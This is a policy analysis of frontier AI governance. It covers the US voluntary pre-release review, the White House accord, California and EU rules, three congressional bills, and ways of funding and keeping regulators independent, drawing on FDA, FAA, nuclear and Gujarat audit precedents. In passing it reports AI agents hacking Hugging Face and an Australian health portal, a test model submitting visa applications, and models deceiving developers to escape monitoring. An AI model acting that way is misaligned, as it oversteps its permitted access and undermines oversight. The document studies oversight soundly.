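The Pentagon dealt with Anthropic as a customer, whereas a regulator would have authority over every frontier developer, including those that sell nothing to the government. The United States has no such federal body. It has promises from six companies and a voluntary review of new models under rules that aren't public. California, the European Union and China already enforce their own rules, and three bills in Congress would create federal ones.

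### The American review of new models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The administration had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change in stance to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities.

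The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Formally, a developer can decline the review or release a model that did badly in it.

Officials then wrote a framework for carrying out the order. CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that it was finished, but in mid-October the public still hadn't seen it. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether participating companies may still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AISI because it tests models from the same companies.

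In September, ARI (2026) and more than two dozen other groups asked Trump to publish the framework. The groups ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that officials might have to withhold parts of it for security reasons, but argued that showing the rules only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

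### Does release depend on government consent?

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and journalists at Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, also think a formal licensing law would mostly write down what the administration already does. They have a point, because the government can hurt an uncooperative company in other ways. In June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that a particular company needs an export licence for particular goods. Mills (2026) writes in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the letter covered the Mythos and Fable models, came after researchers found ways around their safeguards, and was the first use of US export controls directly on model weights. An export licence doesn't authorize a domestic release, but a developer with customers and data centers around the world can't easily do without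 one. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is another warning to companies that consider refusing a request.

Developers don't legally need the government's consent, but they have strong reasons to get it. How often the government's review changes a release is less clear. OpenAI attributed the best-known cancellation of the year, GPT-6.1 Astra, to its own standards. As long as the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a bad review leads to a request, a threat or no action.

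The government has enough informal power to favour one company over another, but it has published no standard that companies could meet or that courts could hold officials to.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the accord

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist. The other members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. That period began on 15 October, when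 the group adopted its charter, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), so it ends on 12 February 2027.

The Force is a committee whose members have other jobs, and it can't make law. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models, but discussed no new rules at its first meeting. Michael is building a system through which companies can warn the government about breaches and other incidents. The first incident the Force dealt with involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Afterwards the Force's leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". The Force can't fine anybody itself, but Ferguson's commission can sue companies and the Pentagon can stop buying from them.

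Clayton also helps to run a working group on the White House accord, which Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed on 29 September. SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026, so the accord also covers xAI. The accord has four layers of protection and originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to the deadlines below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

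| Layer | What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Announce a plan and timetable for safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Technical controls | Have minimum internal standards for them in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board review | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

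The idea is sensible, since an auditor may notice what an internal team misses, and a board can act if managers ignore the auditor. But the accord isn't legally binding, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Stan points out that the accord sets no date for auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Each company also writes its own minimum standards. If an auditor concludes that a model is dangerous, the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop its release.

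### Binding rules in the states and abroad

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, contains the oldest enforceable rules on frontier models in the United States. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the strategy as starting with transparency and using the results as evidence for later regulation.

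New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Under both laws, an incident can include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June 2026 left out this kind of incident.

Neither state requires approval before release. California's legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

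The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The National Law Review reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment kept the duties on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and have them restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. These powers apply to models on the European market. A developer does not need permission to launch a model, and one that it only uses internally may fall outside the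 rules.

Europe's reporting rule already has problems. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes code to programmers. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the AI Office that one of its agents had breached an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI attributes this partly to uncertainty about which incidents the law covers.

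China comes closest to pre-release approval. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The tests mostly cover political and other prohibited content, and the rules exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. Britain has no comparable law. AISI tests models that developers choose to share, and it can't block a release. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the government delayed the bill.

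These systems most commonly require developers to publish how they manage severe risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this, even though governments have become less keen on stricter measures since 2023, when even OpenAI was calling for licences.

### Three bills in Congress

In December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service), and Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A dash marks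 a point the comparison doesn't cover.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside each company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block a release | The Commerce Secretary | The government, whose approval every advanced model needs | The government, if a model is dangerous |
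| Binding standards | Yes, set by government | Implied by the need for approval | None at federal level |
| Limits on pace | CAISI could cap the growth of capabilities, or of the inputs to development | No direct limits | No direct limits |
| Liability | Developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties | – | – |
| Effect on state law | States may go further | States may go further | States may go further |
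| Start date | Emergency powers almost at once, most other rules after 18 months | – | – |

An independent verification organisation is a private body that the government accredits to test or audit developers. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

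Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, mainly because it deals with pace. It would let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, and so in effect ban fully automated research. The Act is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Its main weakness is that most of its rules would apply only 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in April 2027, they would apply from October 2028. That delay is as long as the whole takeoff period in Gan's baseline scenario, though the length of that period was an assumption.

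Until recently, proposals for federal rules came with an override of state rules. In July, Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte introduced a version of the FRONTIER Act that would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk immediately. ARI objected that the private auditors meant to check developers would take years to establish, and that the bill left developers to decide whether to release a dangerous model. Bullock had called an earlier and longer draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of the state laws it would override. As late as September, Senate negotiators wanted both a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Trahan's revised bill drops the override, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

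A weak federal law could be worse than none. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today.

### One model's path to approval

Suppose a company called Alder has trained a model called Heron and wants to sell it. The process here combines elements of the bills and adds a 30-day review from the June order.

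Alder first has to find out whether the law covers Heron. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But developers keep getting better models out of the same compute. Kaplan wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Under this definition, Heron could be the best model in the world and need no approval. A law could instead cover every model from companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research. That would be harder to avoid, but it would miss a small company that improved someone else's open model.

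If the law covers Heron, Alder must notify the regulator, and the timing matters. Suppose Alder finishes training Heron on 1 March and starts using it for the company's own coding and research the next day. If the duty to notify applies only to public releases, Alder can wait until 1 April to notify the regulator. If the regulator then decides on 1 May, Heron will already have been in internal use for two months. By then it may have helped to design its successor or broken into another company's systems. A rule about public releases probably wouldn't have applied to the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face.

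For this reason ARI (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to require examinations before internal as well as external deployment. The SAFE AI Act would require this. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also favours independent monitors inside the companies. These measures would not cover the damage a model could do during training or testing, before anybody deploys it, so a regulator would also need rules on how developers isolate unfinished models. Another bill, described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. The government would then know when internal use was becoming more dangerous, but tracking alone would not stop it.

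During the 30 days, testers try to get Heron to plan a cyberattack, deceive its users or evade supervision. They need the version that customers would get, and one without safeguards to see what someone who stole the model could do with it. If Alder gives them a weaker version or too little computing time, they may miss an ability that appears only with the right prompts and tools.

A regulator also needs enough specialists to carry out its reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a review binds developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year and every review takes a month. On average, two or three reviews will be under way at any time. If each one occupies 20 specialists, the agency needs about 50, and more in the weeks when rivals launch together. A government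 could hire that many, but an agency with only ten testers would have to delay models or approve them after barely examining them.

The regulator can then approve Heron, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as selling it only to vetted customers for the first three months. Officials will mistakenly refuse some safe models and approve some dangerous ones. In an invented example, 10 out of every 200 models are dangerous, and the tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones but also fail 10% of the safe ones. The regulator would stop 8 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and let 2 dangerous ones through, so about 70% of its refusals would be wrong. Testing the 27 refused models again with equally good but independent tests would clear 17 of the safe ones, along with one or two of the dangerous ones. Nobody knows the real error rates. But if dangerous models are rare, even good tests will stop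 many safe ones, which is a reason to prefer conditions to refusals when the evidence is weak.

If the regulator refuses, Alder can appeal, first to a panel within the department and then to a court. Judges are used to checking whether officials followed the law, but they have little experience of deciding whether a model is safe. Courts are also slow. Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon have lasted for months, long enough for a frontier model to go out of date. A deadline for the panel would help, as would a rule that the model stays unreleased during the appeal. Appeals also tend to come from only one side, because a company whose launch is blocked has a strong reason to sue, while people who might suffer from a wrongly approved model often can't show the specific injury that American courts require.

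A regulator would still have work to do after approving a model. In June Alder gives Heron a new set of tools, which may make it more dangerous than anything the testers saw. Reviewing every update would overwhelm the agency, but if the law never required another review, Alder could submit a modest model and improve it later. The regulator also needs a way to withdraw approval after an incident. That works for a model on Alder's own servers, but if Alder has published Heron's weights, the regulator can't recall the copies people already have.

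### A new agency or an existing one?

Congress could give these tasks to existing agencies. In September 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed having the Energy Department run the tests and banning commercial deployment of any advanced model until it met the safety criteria (Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025)). The department's laboratories have supercomputers and long experience with classified weapons research. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The FTC can already sue a developer that misleads customers about safety.

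Using these agencies would save time, but it would divide responsibility for each model. The Energy Department might check Heron for knowledge of weapons while the Commerce Department considered exports, and each could assume that the other had checked whether Heron deceives its supervisors. A medical device regulator could judge a product built on Heron, but not Heron itself.

As a compromise, the three December bills would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, which already houses CAISI. CAISI has tested frontier models and knows the companies. One objection is that the department also exists to promote American business, so its secretary would have to weigh the case for blocking a model against the exports lost. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. An independent commission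 would be better protected from this conflict, but the Senate would have to confirm its members, and they would start without staff or offices.

Giving CAISI the power to stop a launch might also make it worse at testing. Companies have shared models with it voluntarily, and they may be less frank with officials who have that power. A law could make them hand over a model, but it couldn't easily make an engineer mention a vague worry. American aviation deals with this problem by having the National Transportation Safety Board investigate accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration make and enforce the rules. CAISI could likewise do the testing and leave the decision about release to another office.

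The bills disagree about whether government should test models. Supporters of private verifiers argue that nobody yet knows how to test a frontier model properly. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that a funded market would draw money and talent into the science of testing, which now depends on a few small groups, such as METR, that have to negotiate with developers for access. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach, says in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules but that competing verifiers could keep up.

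Competition might instead favour the verifier that passes the most models, depending on who pays it. The Institute for Security and Technology also doubts that a market is necessary. It suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry from scratch. That seems right for the final decision on the most dangerous abilities, some of which involve classified information. Private groups could still design new tests and check the government's work.

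### Approval, disclosure or liability?

Of the three approaches, only approval lets officials stop a model before it reaches the public. The harm from a bad chatbot answer is small enough to correct later, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or that copies itself out of its developer's control, may do damage that courts can't undo.

Critics reply that approval would require officials to make a judgement nobody can yet make. If testers can't say when they have tested enough, official approval may give the public false confidence, and developers may aim to pass the tests instead of making their models safe. This objection is strong against a rule that a model must be proved safe, but weaker against a rule that a model must not fail certain tests, for example by giving a novice working instructions for a nerve agent. A regulator could begin with a short list of such failures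 and extend it as the science improved.

Another objection is that officials could withhold approval to punish companies they dislike. A federal judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic, and approval power would be a more direct weapon than a supply chain designation. But officials already have informal power over releases, and no published criteria restrain them. A statute with written standards, deadlines and appeals could protect developers better than they are now, as long as the courts enforced it.

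Disclosure is less open to abuse and costs much less. It also works sooner, because developers can publish safety plans long before anyone agrees on a test. California's summaries of internal risks show that disclosure can cover models that approval for public releases would miss. But it relies on companies to recognise and admit their problems. OpenAI's agent breached the Australian health portal in June, and Information Age reports that the government didn't hear about it until September. Even prompt disclosure helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. ARI and its allies told the Senate that transparency would keep falling short unless binding federal standards accompanied it.

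Liability doesn't require officials to predict anything, which is why Bryan and Teodoridis prefer it in most cases. The SAFE AI Act's version would suit incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim had no contract with OpenAI and nobody had told the agents to attack it. Ordinary negligence law might require the victim to prove that OpenAI had been careless, using evidence that only OpenAI has. The Institute for Security and Technology believes liability for severe harms would give a developer's other duties consequences, but adds that lawmakers have yet to turn the principle into a workable standard. Liability would still do little about a catastrophe that cost more than the developer was worth.

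The three approaches also depend on one another. A regulator can use incident reports to decide what to test for, and a court can use test results to help decide whether a developer was careless. The approaches needn't all start at once. A duty to report incidents and a narrow power to halt a dangerous model need few staff and could take effect within weeks of a law passing, whereas routine approval needs testers, criteria and an appeals panel. The SAFE AI Act already separates its emergency powers from the rest. Congress could shorten the Act's 18-month wait by having CAISI hire and test under the voluntary scheme now, so that the agency has experienced staff when the binding rules begin.

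## Who should pay the regulator, and can it stay independent?

An AI regulator could get most of its money from the companies it oversees and still be fairly independent, if the law fixes what they pay and they can't choose who examines them. Other industries have tried most of the likely ways to pay for inspections, and their experience suggests that the source of the money matters less than who can withdraw it and whether inspectors can get information without the company's permission.

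| Funding route | How it works | How it could distort decisions |
|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Congress votes a budget each year. | Politicians can starve an agency that annoys them or their donors. |
| Industry fees | Developers pay a yearly charge, or pay for each review. | Developers may demand faster reviews in return. |
| Levy on computing power | Developers pay in proportion to the compute they use. | The regulator may lose income if it slows the industry. |
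| Payment by the audited company | Each developer hires and pays a private auditor. | An auditor who fails a model may lose the client. |

A regulator that employed 200 specialists at $500,000 each and spent another $100 million a year on testing would cost $200 million a year. If five developers split this equally, each would pay $40 million, or less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The developers could easily afford the fee, but each would supply a fifth of the regulator's income.

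American bank regulation shows why it could be dangerous for a regulator to depend on fees from the companies it oversees. The Office of Thrift Supervision got its income from the savings banks it supervised, and a bank could move to another regulator by changing its charter. A Senate inquiry reported in 2011 that one bank, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12–15% of the office's income. Examiners found serious problems with the bank's mortgage lending for years, but their superiors rarely forced it to fix them. The bank collapsed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress voted to abolish the office two years later.

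Revenue from a levy on compute would grow with the industry. A charge of 0.05% on the $410 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent on capital investments in 2025 would have raised about $205 million. But a levy on all compute would tax safety research, and exempting safety research would encourage developers to relabel other work as safety. If the regulator kept the proceeds, it could cut its own budget by slowing development. Congress could avoid this by sending the money to the Treasury and setting the regulator's budget separately.

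### Drug fees and deadlines

American drug companies have helped pay for the review of their own products since 1992. In the 2025 fiscal year, the fee for a new drug application was usually about $4.3 million, and fees cover roughly two thirds of what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends on regulating human drugs. In return, the agency agreed to work faster. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, which was good for patients waiting for the drugs. By 2008, the agency was promising to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

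That year Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of whether the deadlines affected safety. They found that safety problems later emerged with 14% of the drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline, compared with 3% of those it approved at other times. The FDA disputed the data, and Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that his revised analysis still found the link, although the rate for the other drugs rose to 5%.

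Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) later found that approvals cluster just before deadlines and that drugs approved then have more safety problems afterwards. Three FDA staff members, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious confounding factors. For example, difficult drugs might take longer to review and also be riskier. The evidence that approvals cluster before deadlines is therefore stronger than the evidence that deadlines cause safety problems.

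An AI regulator with 30 days for each review would probably see a similar pile-up, especially when several companies launched at once. It would need the right to pause the review period when a developer's evidence was incomplete, and a missed deadline shouldn't count as approval. In an interview with Harvard News Office (2008), Carpenter suggested a more flexible system that relied on "stable growth in FDA resources". Bargaining over fees may be a bigger problem for AI than for drugs. The FDA renegotiates its goals with industry every five years, and hundreds of companies have an interest in the outcome. Five frontier developers would agree on their demands much more easily.

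### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In most audits, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Among 473 plants that had to submit yearly audits, the researchers randomly assigned about half to new rules.

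| | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Independent rechecks | None that affected auditors | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

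A proper audit at a typical plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so auditors who charged 24,000 under the usual rules presumably skipped some of the measurements. Gujarat's rules already included safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's work under one set with its work under the other. The auditors had evidently responded to their incentives, so the state didn't need to find more honest ones.

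The plants then cut their pollution by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the threat of punishment, since the regulator would now get more reliable reports. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the plants had their electricity or water cut off at least once for breaking the rules. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, with the plants paying a fixed price.

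An AI regulator could copy the central fund and the surprise rechecks. Random assignment would help less, because only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Rechecks would also be harder to interpret, because two competent teams can disagree about whether a model would deceive its supervisors, while two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. The experiment tested its changes together, so nobody knows how well one or two of them would work alone.

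### Boeing's employees as inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers appoint some of their own employees to check designs on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all of the work itself.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down. A House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without key FAA officials knowing. In 2013 Boeing staff had decided not to present the software to outsiders as a new function, a description that might have led to closer scrutiny and more pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to this. In a 2016 company survey,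 39% of the employees in that role who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

Besides delegation, deception was also a cause. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a company can mislead a government inspector too. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reforms but gave the FAA a say in choosing the representatives and made managers liable for interfering with them.

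AI developers will probably keep doing much of their own testing, because they know their models best. The MAX case suggests that developers should have to tell the regulator when a model becomes more capable after its review, and that employees who test on the regulator's behalf should report to it directly. The FAA had established engineering standards and decades of accident records to check Boeing's work against. Without these, an AI regulator that delegated as much would be less likely to notice a mistake.

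### Who pays for nuclear safety

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers nearly all its budget from the industry, but Congress sets that budget. The owner of a power reactor pays about $5 million a year, and applicants pay more than $300 for each hour of staff review. Reactor owners can't switch to a more lenient regulator, as savings banks could.

Hourly fees penalise unfamiliar designs. The first company to propose a new type of reactor pays while staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learn about it, and later applicants benefit from what the staff learned. In 2024 Congress lowered the hourly rate for advanced reactors. A developer with an unusual AI model would have the same problem if its regulator charged by the hour, so taxpayers should probably pay for inventing tests and developers should pay for applying them.

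Compulsory fees didn't stop the NRC from worrying about the industry's finances. In 2001 its staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it for inspection by 31 December, but the NRC let the plant run until February. Workers soon found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited in large part to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. Officials who could delay a model worth billions of dollars would feel similar pressure, even if taxpayers paid their salaries.

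### Who would audit the AI companies?

The White House accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did under the usual rules. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's evaluators include METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic also announced a business partnership, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, but the partnership still gives it a commercial reason to avoid a dispute.

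The companies could improve the accord without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund and let CAISI choose the auditors and recheck a sample of their work.

Two of the bills in Congress would have the government accredit private verification organisations, so it could remove bad ones. Gujarat had the same power. That power works only if officials check the verifiers' reports and are willing to remove one of the few organisations that can do the job.

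In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set target outcomes, such as a maximum rate for a certain type of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would write the detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to find better or cheaper methods. A regulator whose clients missed the government's target could lose its licence.

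Private regulators could keep up with a fast-changing technology and pay market salaries, but the government has to be able to tell whether a company has met its target. It can do this for common failures, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice. But for a type of catastrophe that has never happened, the clients of strict and lax regulators would all have perfect records until the first one.

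In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han model a regulatory market and warn against paying private regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour. Companies would adjust to how hard the regulators were looking, so the regulators would gain little from better detection methods. The researchers prefer to pay regulators routinely and withhold the money from any that miss a danger they should have caught.

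Another option is a self-regulatory organisation, a single body that the industry runs and pays for. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton may allow AI companies to create one for safety and security standards. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members, but the commission reviews its rules and can overturn its penalties.

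Nuclear power is a closer parallel. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them confidentially. Poor grades can raise a plant's insurance costs. The utilities had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. They also knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could step in if they didn't cooperate.

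AI developers also stand to suffer from one another's accidents, but they compete much harder than the utilities, most of which had local monopolies. In Gan's model, this shared danger doesn't stop them from racing. Without a public regulator above it, a self-regulatory body would also let a few large companies write the rules for their future competitors.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

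METR took no payment for its November assessment of Anthropic, but it depended on the company for access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

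METR's access revealed information the public would otherwise have missed. In August Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

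These findings suggest that METR can criticise a company it relies on. In May, METR (2026) had made a stronger criticism, writing that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic could still decide which evidence the public saw, because it had the right to redact any non-public information from the November 2026 assessment. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the previous year's redactions as relatively small and justified on balance. The 2026 redactions were much heavier and covered evidence of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic may be right that publishing this evidence would have helped rivals.

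But a company can keep secrets from its rivals without keeping them from officials. The FDA, for example, reads drug companies' confidential manufacturing methods and doesn't publish them. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted assessment. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied that day in a letter with the same title, asking to see the assessment in confidence by 11 December.

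Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its published criticisms suggest that these ties haven't silenced it, though nobody can know what a more distant evaluator would have written.

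The evaluators' lack of authority is harder to dismiss. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but they are there because Anthropic invited them. METR had earlier said, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it didn't claim to provide meaningful oversight. Amodei has compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have a legal right to be there, as do the NRC inspectors stationed at every American nuclear plant. The NRC also moves its inspectors after at most seven years so that they don't become too friendly with the plant's staff.

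### Hiring experts and keeping them independent

A regulator with a legal right to see everything would still need people who knew what to look for. Most US civil servants can't earn a salary above about $200,000, while Anthropic has advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares. Congress has let financial regulators pay more than other agencies, and it could do the same for CAISI. The regulator might not have to match company salaries, since some specialists will accept less for public work. Britain's AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. But at $500,000 a person, including computing time, the $10 million that CAISI's predecessor received in 2024 would pay for only 20 specialists. Reviewing 30 models a year would take about 50.

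Testers also need enough computing power. A developer that donates it can limit how many tests they run. Renting chips elsewhere wouldn't solve this, because a company is unlikely to let an unreleased model leave its own servers. The law could require each developer to reserve a set amount of capacity for the regulator. It should also stop developers from reading the tests, because developers who see them could train their models to pass.

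People with these skills can easily find jobs at the companies they oversee or fund. On 31 July 2026 British officials learned that Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, intended to work for Anthropic. In August they agreed that he could stay at ARIA if he kept out of decisions that might benefit the company. The appointment became public on 2 September. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called his dual role a clear conflict of interest. Clifford resigned on 6 September, so the arrangement that officials had considered acceptable lasted only four days after the public learned of it. McDonald (2026), the science minister, allowed him to remain until November under stricter conditions, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic. In their letters, neither Onwurah nor McDonald accused Clifford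 of favouring the company.

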